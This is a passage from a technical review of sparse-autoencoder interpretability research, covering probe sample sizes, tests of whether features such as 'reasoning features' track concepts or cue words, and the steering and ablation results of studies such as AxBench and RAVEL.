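$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4. Unlimited negative examples reduce it to 0.2, the same as having ten of each. Beyond that point, only more positive examples help.

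Artificial text can supply some of the positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write enough new spam to double the positive set. This raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples did. Expanding the set 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style. Larger models also tended to need fewer positive examples.

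These results make probes a realistic option for someone with only a few examples, but both concepts were fairly favourable test cases. Spam is easy for a language model to recognise, and the researchers kept only examples where the model knew the right answer. The extra negative examples also helped less on a different kind of spam, text messages. With 1 to 10 positive examples, they raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

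Choosing a proxy feature on a contrast set still requires labels, and the best of many features may match those labels by chance. Training a single probe avoids the search over features, but a probe has thousands of weights and can fit 10 examples perfectly by chance. Both the feature and the probe therefore need testing on new examples.

That test may require more positive examples than the training did. With 10 positive test examples and unlimited negative ones, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the AUROC would exceed 0.65 about one time in 20. Tyagi and Heimersheim could evaluate their probes because their datasets included held-out positive examples. A researcher with only ten examples of a behaviour can train a probe on them, but then has none left to test it.

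## Testing whether a substitute tracks the concept

Researchers need texts picked or written to test whether a substitute tracks the concept or something that accompanies it, such as the word "wait" in reasoning text. Held-out examples from the same sources cannot show which one it tracks.

| Test | Texts needed | How a poor proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at every strength | A sample of the feature's firings, from weakest to strongest | Only its strongest firings match the concept |
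| Recall | Cases of the concept, collected without looking at the feature | It misses many of them |
| Stability | Rewordings that keep the concept | It stops firing when the wording changes |
| Silence | Texts with the usual words and style but without the concept | It fires anyway |

### Weak activations

People tend to name a feature after its strongest activations, which may be a small part of what it does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, makes this complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. At very high strength the feature clearly represents the bridge, but the post estimates from a published graph that activations this strong make up less than 10 per cent of the total. At the median activation, Anthropic's automatic rating was "irrelevant" to the bridge.

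How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who steers the model by forcing the feature far above its normal range needs only its strongest activations to correspond to the bridge. A monitor that shut a model down whenever a "code error" feature fired would raise constant false alarms, and raising its threshold would make it miss some real errors.

One reply to the post proposes weighting each firing by its strength, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. An invented feature shows how much the choice of measure matters:

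| Strength | Firings | Firings on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 76 |
| 3 | 220 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 14 |

The feature's precision is 0.16 if every firing counts equally and 0.53 if firings are weighted by strength. A threshold that keeps only the strongest firings raises precision to 0.95 but removes 80 of the feature's 156 correct firings. Someone building a detector should report precision and recall at the threshold they will use. The weighted figure is more relevant to what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation.

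*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) measured how a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. An evaluator saw five short texts, four of which activated a feature at a similar strength, and had to find the one that did not activate it. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model and averaged 64 per cent, or 78 per cent on the strongest activations. Weak activations were harder, but accuracy stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75 per cent even at low strengths.

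Weak activations are therefore not just noise. However, the odd text out came from a pool of texts that activate other features, so it was usually easy to spot. Weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks would have passed this test as easily as activations on the bridge.

In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one at a different strength. A language model found a very weak example among very strong ones 51 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance at finding a strong example among weak ones. We would expect this if the texts that activate the feature strongly share a narrow theme and those that activate it weakly share a looser one.

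### Recall on independently chosen cases

Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of texts like its own examples on which it fires. They found that well-labelled features often fail to fire on such texts. In SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, and rose when more features could fire at once. The real decline may be steeper, because rare and context-dependent features had to be discarded, and these made up 51 per cent of the sample from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79 per cent of the sample from the largest. A researcher who uses a larger dictionary to find a missing concept should therefore expect its features to miss more cases.

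Sensitivity measures recall on the feature's own theme, so high sensitivity is not enough for a proxy. A Golden Gate Bridge feature used as a proxy for bridges could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss almost every other bridge. To measure recall on the researcher's concept, the cases must come from somewhere else, such as human labels or an existing dataset. The forum post suggests a simple version for the bridge feature, which is to search a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation on each occurrence.

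Small samples can mislead here too. If a feature fires on all 20 of 20 independent cases, its true recall could still be as low as 0.86, since a feature with that recall would fire on all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$).

### How researchers found "reasoning features"

The most thorough use of these tests has been on SAE features for reasoning. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and several groups have reported features for behaviours in it. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, for example, describes features for behaviours such as backtracking in DeepSeek-R1.

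In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) introduced ReasonScore, a score for finding such features. They listed the words that were much more common in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought than in ordinary written solutions to the same problems. From these they chose ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration, like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively".

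They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each feature $i$, let $q_i^{\text{near}}$ be its share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and $q_i^{\text{far}}$ its share everywhere else. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = q_i^{\text{near}} \, H_i^{0.7} - q_i^{\text{far}}$$

$H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 1 if the feature responds equally to all of them and 0 if it responds to only one, so a feature that responds only to "wait" cannot get a positive score. If a feature responds equally to two of the ten, its near share is multiplied by 0.43.

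Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 features with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Features score lower if they detect a single word, but higher if they detect the ten words as a group. The score relies on the assumption that these words mark moments of reasoning and cannot test it.

### Inserting a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the words that come with it. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

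- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text merely because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording or style but keeps the reasoning.

They took written-out reasoning from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. The comparison text was mostly ordinary web text from the Pile. They cut all the text into 64-token pieces, recorded each feature's highest activation on each piece, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. In the main experiments, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the features did separate the two kinds of text.

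The study covers 22 configurations. Fourteen combine seven choices of model and layer with the two datasets, and six more use three other models. The last two repeat one configuration with AUROC or a ratio of firing rates instead of Cohen's d.

For each feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens that activated it most strongly in reasoning text. They inserted a few of these tokens, usually three, into 500 ordinary texts and compared the feature's activations with those on 500 untouched texts. They tried eight methods of insertion, such as putting the tokens at the front, scattering them or inserting short phrases, and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect. The right-hand column below gives each of their thresholds as the probability that the feature activates more on a text with inserted tokens than on an untouched one, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

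| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | Below 56%, or uncertain |

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes in the 14 main configurations, and between 43 and 96 per cent did across all 22. These totals include weak effects, where insertion only slightly improves on even odds. The strongest class alone made up 23 to 66 per cent of candidates in the main configurations.

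Taking the best of eight methods should inflate the results only a little. With 500 pieces in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so even the lowest threshold is about three standard errors above zero. Ma and colleagues did not insert unrelated tokens as a control, which is a more serious problem. Some of the increase could come from disrupting the text rather than from the particular words.

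They also compared activation sizes for one layer of Gemma-3-12B. Inserting words raised the average from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text, but the average depends heavily on a few very large values. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted words accounted for only about a third of the difference in medians.

Another of their results does not depend on insertion. For the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. A general reasoning feature should appear on both lists, so most of these features seem to reflect something specific to one dataset.

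### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that did not respond to inserted words could still be responding to a style or sentence pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to up to 20 of these features per configuration. It saw the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

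- **False positives** have the suspected pattern but no reasoning. One counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning text.
- **False negatives** paraphrase the feature's top reasoning texts. One counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

The model wrote five examples of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each. It then output a verdict on the feature.

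None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria, and 236 of the model's verdicts on them were high-confidence. None of the 126 features tested in the other configurations met the criteria either. One feature fired on a description of a corporate safety manual that "categorizes" risks and "break[s] down" protocols, but not when a speaker planned to "split the big task into smaller bits".

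Finding three counterexamples of each kind does not establish a high error rate. A feature that failed on only 10 per cent of targeted texts would still have a 0.89 probability of producing at least three errors of a given kind in 50 attempts. The speed of the search is better evidence. Ma and colleagues report that 75 per cent of features needed at most two rounds, although this figure covers 153 features rather than 248. At a 10 per cent error rate, the probability of at least three errors of a given kind in two rounds (ten attempts) is only 0.07. Most of these features must therefore fail on much more than 10 per cent of targeted texts.

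Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one "non-reasoning" text, a speaker assembling a bookshelf needs to determine which board goes at the bottom and looks for pre-drilled holes, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were meant to keep. For example, a passage in which the speaker plans an answer about AI ethics became a plain statement about where the ethical risks are greatest.

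The same language model proposed the hypotheses, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts. Ma and colleagues also did not run the procedure on a feature widely accepted as a good match, so nobody knows how often it would reject one.

### Why a sparse code may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such results. Suppose reasoning texts share one stable cue, such as the word "wait", but vary in many other ways, including phrasing and how they divide a problem into steps. An SAE can represent the cue with one strongly active feature. The other variation is spread thinly over many directions, and the sparsity penalty sets small activations to zero. The SAE's code therefore keeps the cue but loses most of the other variation.

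In symbols, they write the activation on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is random, with its variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to $\mathbf{v}_1$. Its average squared length is 1, so $b$ sets the total amount of variation. The dictionary $\mathbf{W}$ is assumed to be perfect, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions. The feature activations $\mathbf{z}$ minimize

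$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} |z_i|$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, each activation has a separate solution. The penalty shrinks every component of $\mathbf{h}$ by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The other components have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which drops below $\lambda/2$ when $k$ is large. The theorem bounds how much of the variation remains on average:

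$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2\big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64 per cent of its squared size, whatever the value of $k$. An exact formula in the proof gives the share of the variation that survives:

| Directions sharing the variation | Share of its squared size kept |
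|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.0006% |

A similar result holds for Top-K SAEs, where the share kept is at most roughly proportional to $K \log k / k$. Unlike feature absorption, this mechanism does not require a specific concept nested inside a general one.

The theorem's algebra applies to any stable direction, not only to one for a word cue. If a model had a single stable direction for "reasoning is taking place", the same argument would imply that an SAE keeps it. The conclusion about cues follows from the assumption that reasoning texts have only a cue in common. Evenly spread variation is also the hardest case for a sparse code. If a few directions dominated, perhaps for backtracking or checking, they could survive. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and do not claim that it describes how SAEs train.

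### What the earlier evidence still supports

Besides using ReasonScore, Galichin and colleagues amplified individual features while the model solved problems. They reported results for seven features on three benchmarks, AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (science). Amplifying six of the seven raised accuracy on all three. The largest gain was on AIME, from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, which is four more problems out of 30. The gains on MATH-500 were at most 2.2 percentage points and are probably partly due to chance, because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose which features to test further.

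These results suggest that the features affect how the model reasons, but a feature for cue words could have the same effect. If amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, the model may then check its work using abilities it already had. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which simple changes to word use and output length improved scores on such benchmarks. Longer outputs don't fully explain the gains, though, because the feature with the largest gain on AIME made the outputs slightly shorter.

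Ma and colleagues amplified three features of Gemma-3-12B and found no improvement. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent. This does not refute the earlier result, because the model and the features were different. Ma and colleagues did use Galichin and colleagues' SAE in the insertion and counterexample tests. In those tests, 77 per cent of candidate features were token-driven on one dataset and 59 per cent on the other, and none of the 40 features tested further was genuine. But Ma and colleagues had selected the candidates by Cohen's d, so we don't know how the 46 ReasonScore features would do.

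Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in SAEs trained under other conditions, counting a feature as present if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They found none in an SAE of the base model, which has had no reasoning training. They found 4 per cent after training that SAE further on reasoning text, and 60 per cent when they then also switched to the reasoning model. The features seem to depend on reasoning training, but a feature for the model's habit of writing "wait" would too, if the model acquired that habit in the same training.

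### Separating the cue from the concept

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond to these findings with chunk-level SAEs, which average the model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them, so that a single word has less influence. They trained these and two token-level SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and looked for features matching five narrower concepts, including planning, backtracking and causal explanation.

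For each concept, a language model wrote 500 passages. The researchers used 400 to choose a feature and kept 100 for testing. They set the feature's threshold so that it fired on at most 5 per cent of ordinary documents. After they had fixed the feature and threshold, a language model wrote two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and one that did the reverse. Unlike a search for counterexamples, this method produces error rates for both stability and silence.

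With the cue words removed, the best chunk-level feature detected 66 per cent of the backtracking passages, while the token-level features detected less than 5 per cent. However, the new versions were tailored to the token-level SAEs. The passages without cues left out the words that had activated those SAEs, and the passages without reasoning included them. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that real passages often lack such words. A fair comparison of designs would also need passages built around whatever activates the chunk-level features.

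Wang and colleagues' combined score, the average of recall without cues and correct silence on cues alone, should also be compared with the 50 per cent that a feature would get by never firing. The token-level SAEs scored below that, at 46.6 and 25.9 per cent, while three versions of one chunk-level design scored between 59.2 and 64.0 per cent. Pooling also affects the results. When they pooled one token-level SAE's activations over 128-token chunks, it detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages but correctly ignored 24 points more of the passages with only cues.

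The 66 per cent result is still evidence that a single feature can detect some cases of a concept after cue words are removed. But it concerns backtracking, which is easier to define than reasoning in general, and the feature still misses a third of cases.

### How strict the tests should be

Ma and colleagues use a deliberately strict definition. It excludes a feature that responds both to reasoning and to its usual wording. They acknowledge that such mixed features may exist and that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. Words such as "therefore" are evidence of reasoning, so a good detector might use them. Few detectors would pass a test in which a capable language model searches for three false positives and three false negatives.

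The criteria fit the claim that Ma and colleagues set out to test. Calling something a reasoning feature implies that it responds to reasoning however the text is worded. A weaker claim, such as that a feature helps collect chains of thought from a large corpus, requires less evidence.

Whatever the claim, reporting a substitute's error rate on a stated kind of text is more useful than calling it genuine or not genuine. Linear probes trained on the same contrast set need the same tests because they can also learn cue words.

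## Substitutes in steering and ablation

A feature can track a concept across every kind of text and still have no influence on what the model writes. Researchers test influence by steering, which adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, or by ablation, which removes it. Both methods depend on the decoder, while detection depends on the encoder, so a substitute feature that detects a concept well may still be a poor choice for controlling the model's output.

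### Adding, clamping and removing

The usual interventions differ in how much of a direction they add or subtract. Here the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1.

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add the direction with strength $s$ | $\mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}_i$ |
| Clamp the feature to a value $c$ | $\mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$ |
| Zero-ablate the feature | $\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ |
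| Project out the direction | $\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ |

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe clamping as computing the SAE's error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, setting one feature to $c$, decoding, and adding the error back. This changes $\mathbf{x}$ only through that feature. Arad and colleagues' formula doesn't add the error back, so even a strength of zero would replace $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and might change the output.

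If a feature's activation is 3 on one token and 0 on the next, adding 16 raises it to 19 and 16, while clamping to 16 makes it 16 on both. Zero-ablation lowers it from 3 to 0 on the first token and does nothing to the second. Zero-ablation therefore misses part of a concept when a narrower feature has absorbed that part. For example, ablating a "starts with S" feature has no effect on "short" if the feature doesn't fire there. Projecting out the feature's direction also removes the part of that direction that other features contribute.

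Steering often sets features to values far outside their normal range. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

### A direction at an angle to the concept

Suppose a model represents a concept by $(1, 0)$ and something unrelated by $(0, 1)$, and the closest feature has the decoder direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.8. Adding it with strength 10 moves the activation by 8 along the concept and 6 along the unrelated direction. Raising the strength to 12.5 gives the full 10 along the concept, but the unwanted movement also grows, to 7.5. The ratio between the two depends only on the angle:

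| Cosine similarity with the concept | Unwanted movement per unit along the concept |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 0.30 | 3.18 |

Several studies count two features as the same when their cosine similarity reaches 0.7. Steering with a substitute at that threshold moves the activation slightly more in directions orthogonal to the concept than along the concept itself.

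Removal has the same problem. Projecting out $(0.8, 0.6)$ turns an activation of $(5, 0)$, which contains only the concept, into $(1.8, -2.4)$. Over a third of the concept remains, and the second component, which was zero, is now negative. An activation of $(0, 5)$, which contains none of the concept, becomes $(-2.4, 3.2)$.

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) project concept directions out of the final representations of image models, then measure how well a classifier still works on images that lack the concept. They call harm to these images "collateral damage". A linear support vector machine trained on labels found directions that separated the concepts very well, but removing those directions still caused collateral damage, often more than removing directions built from SAE features.

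The unwanted movement may be harmless if later layers don't use it, but it may also be the whole reason an intervention works. If the behaviour in the example depends only on the unrelated direction, adding the proxy changes the behaviour even though the concept has no effect on it.

### Why a detector may not control anything

The simplest reason is that a model can hold two copies of the same information and use only one. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, illustrate this with an activation $(X, X)$ and an output that equals the second coordinate. A regression of the output on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but raising that coordinate alone doesn't change the output.

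More text would not expose the mistake, because the two coordinates always move together in ordinary text. The data are therefore consistent with a model that uses the first, the second or both. Steering moves one without the other. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction that the observed examples do not span, no statistic computed from those examples can determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect. This applies to every score used to rank features on a contrast set.

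A feature can also fire too late to control what it detects. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes features that fire only on or after a statement the model has made up, so they can flag the statement but not prevent it.

How well a feature steers also depends on its layer. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to fire on the tokens their decoder directions promote, but boosting them rarely made the model produce those tokens. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between usually did poorly at both. A researcher who finds a good detector in an early layer may therefore need a different feature, from a later layer, for steering.

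### Selecting features by their effect

If firing is an unreliable guide, a researcher can rank features by an estimate of what changing them would do. Let $F$ be an output, such as the log-probability of an answer, and $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ the change an intervention makes to the activation. The attribution is

$$\alpha = \text{average over prompts of } \Delta(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{x})$$

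The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each coordinate. One backward pass per prompt computes the gradient and gives estimates for every feature at once. In the two-dimensional example, the edit is $(8, 6)$. If the output depends only on the unrelated direction, the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the attribution is $(0, 1) \cdot (8, 6) = 6$.

Guo and colleagues tested attribution on four pairs of models and SAEs, with tasks such as recalling capitals and doing simple arithmetic. For one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the wider comparison is consistent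 with it. When an ablation had any effect, gradients predicted its sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and linear probes in 17 to 35 per cent.

The probes do worse than a coin toss partly because of the scoring. They read only the final token, where many of the features never fire, so they often predicted no effect. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. A fairer test is how often each score picked the candidate with the largest steering effect when the steering step equaled the feature's maximum activation. Attribution picked it in 16 of 28 cases, the importance test in 3 and the probe's coefficient in 1.

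Attribution assumes the gradient stays constant along the edit. At five times the maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half its size for most features. Attribution is therefore better suited to ablation and gentle steering than to clamping at ten times the maximum. It also measures only the effect on one output, so a feature can have high attribution for reasons unrelated to the concept.

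The output score of Arad and colleagues tests a large change directly. They boost a feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the tokens its decoder direction promotes. For the token with the best rank, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}$$

and the score is the increase in $P$. Dropping features with scores below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the average number of promoted tokens in each steered text by about 0.4, from a base of 0.5 to 0.6. Dropping random features made no significant difference. Some improvement was to be expected, because the score and the measure of success use the same token lists.

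Features with high input and output scores can still steer towards the wrong thing. One such feature fires on "contact" and promotes "contact", "contacts" and, further down its list, "lenses". When Arad and colleagues boosted it, the model wrote "lenses" repeatedly. The feature seems to promote words that usually follow the concept, which may not be what someone steering towards the concept wants.

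### SAE features against prompts and labelled directions

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared SAE features with other methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. To test steering, they gave the Gemma models ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and scored the responses to the other five.

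A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. Any rating of 0 makes the score 0, as when a response mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
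| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is among the best detectors but the worst at steering in this table, so SAE features are not the only good detectors that steer poorly. The difference of means steers better than the probe, as expected if it is closer to the direction the model itself adds. It beat the label-matched SAE feature on about 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half, so its advantage is real but small compared with prompting's.

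AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, so it leaves out every concept without a feature and cannot measure coverage. This omission favours SAEs, but inaccurate labels count against them, and Wu and colleagues accept that such labels explain part of the SAEs' poor result. They also note that the labels lean towards single tokens and miss abstract ideas.

Later work raised the SAE scores by selecting features differently. With an output-score threshold of 0.1, Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Their own run without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised the score by less than a factor of two at one layer and by about a fifth at the other. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed. The filter shows which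 concepts the dictionary can steer towards, but it does not provide better features for the rest.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the dictionary to choose the concepts. They matched single features to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and the 50 best matches on each site, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering scores came close to that of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but remained below that of prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features whose firing closely matches a concept often do control it. The result is weak evidence about a concept chosen in advance, which may not be among the 50 best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as "controlled *damage*" to the model.

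Sets of features can do better than single ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with many features at once and compared the result with a difference of means. The best feature set changed sentiment in Llama-2-7B 67 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the difference of means. On Gemma-2-2B the gaps were smaller, and the feature sets did no better on conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge.

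Liu and colleagues' rankings were still far from ideal. In one experiment, they kept the 50 top-ranked features and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, which can leave closely related features with very different scores. Adding the nearest neighbours of top features usually helped, but often by only one or two percentage points.

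### Interpretability and steering across 90 dictionaries

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether choosing the SAE with the clearest features helps steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by the accuracy of its feature labels. They scored steering following AxBench, with 100 concepts per SAE taken from those labels.

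They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and indistinguishable from zero among the densest. These correlations are across whole dictionaries, so they do not establish whether a clearly labelled feature steers better than an obscure one in the same dictionary.

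Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much boosting them changes the model's confidence in its next token. For the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, they define

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{boosted}} - C_k^{\text{original}}$$

The best choice was $k = 1$, which uses only the most likely token. If boosting a feature raises that token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, $\Delta C_1$ is $-0.69$. Features with large changes in either direction become candidates.

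| Steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Part of the gain may come from testing several subsets of features for each SAE and keeping the best one. After selection, $\tau_b$ fell to 0.08, which is consistent with no relationship.

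Researchers can use change in confidence to find features that strongly affect the output, but this measure does not depend on any particular concept. A researcher whose concept has no matching feature still has to test whether any of these features affects the output in the intended way.

### Side effects on related facts

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether features can edit one fact at a time. It runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copies the values of the chosen features, and inserts them while the model processes a sentence about Paris. If the features represent the continent, the model's output should now place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there.

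The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two. An intervention that did nothing would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100 per cent, so an overall score of about 50 per cent is no better than doing nothing.

On the RAVEL benchmark, SAE features for Llama 2 7B scored 48.6 per cent on unseen entities. A method that learned directions from examples of the intended changes, and was also trained to keep other attributes fixed, scored 60.1 per cent. The SAE was an early design, and leaving the reconstruction error out of its interventions may have damaged the other attributes. Supervised directions still seem to have the advantage. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) introduces a method that beats most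 published methods on RAVEL but trails a supervised search for directions in all six comparisons.

Some side effects come from the model rather than from a poor substitute. A direction trained only to change a city's continent also changed its time zone 62 per cent of the time, and further training to isolate the continent largely solved this. But country and language remained entangled under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude. A substitute for "country" that also changes the language may therefore be as good as any direction available.

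Using more features for an attribute generally raised the cause score but lowered isolation, so combining several proxies can make side effects worse. Better dictionaries do not necessarily help. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduces feature splitting and absorption, but its SAEs did about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports an isolation score of 0.65 for its SAE, better than the designs it was compared with, but that score still leaves many unintended changes.

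### What a success or a failure permits

If steering with a proxy changes the behaviour, the direction affects that behaviour under those conditions. This does not show that the direction represents the concept, because the effect could come from a part of the direction unrelated to the concept, or from general disruption. Failure is harder to interpret, because the proxy may be a poor substitute, other features may carry the same information, or the intervention may be too weak. Any of these could explain failed attempts to steer with features labelled as deception.

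Steering or ablating random features controls for the disruption that any edit might cause. The random features should fire about as often as the proxy, and the edits should be the same size. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on SAE research, builds such a comparison into its steering score by counting only the gain over the stronger of its control conditions. Korznikov and colleagues showed the need for such controls when they found that a partly random SAE did as well as a trained one on RAVEL.

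A supervised direction can serve as a control for the proxy. If a difference of means at the same layer changes the behaviour and the proxy does not, the proxy is probably the problem. If neither changes it, the layer, the strength or the labels may be wrong, or a single direction may not control the behaviour. A linear probe is a poor choice for this control because probes steered badly in AxBench.

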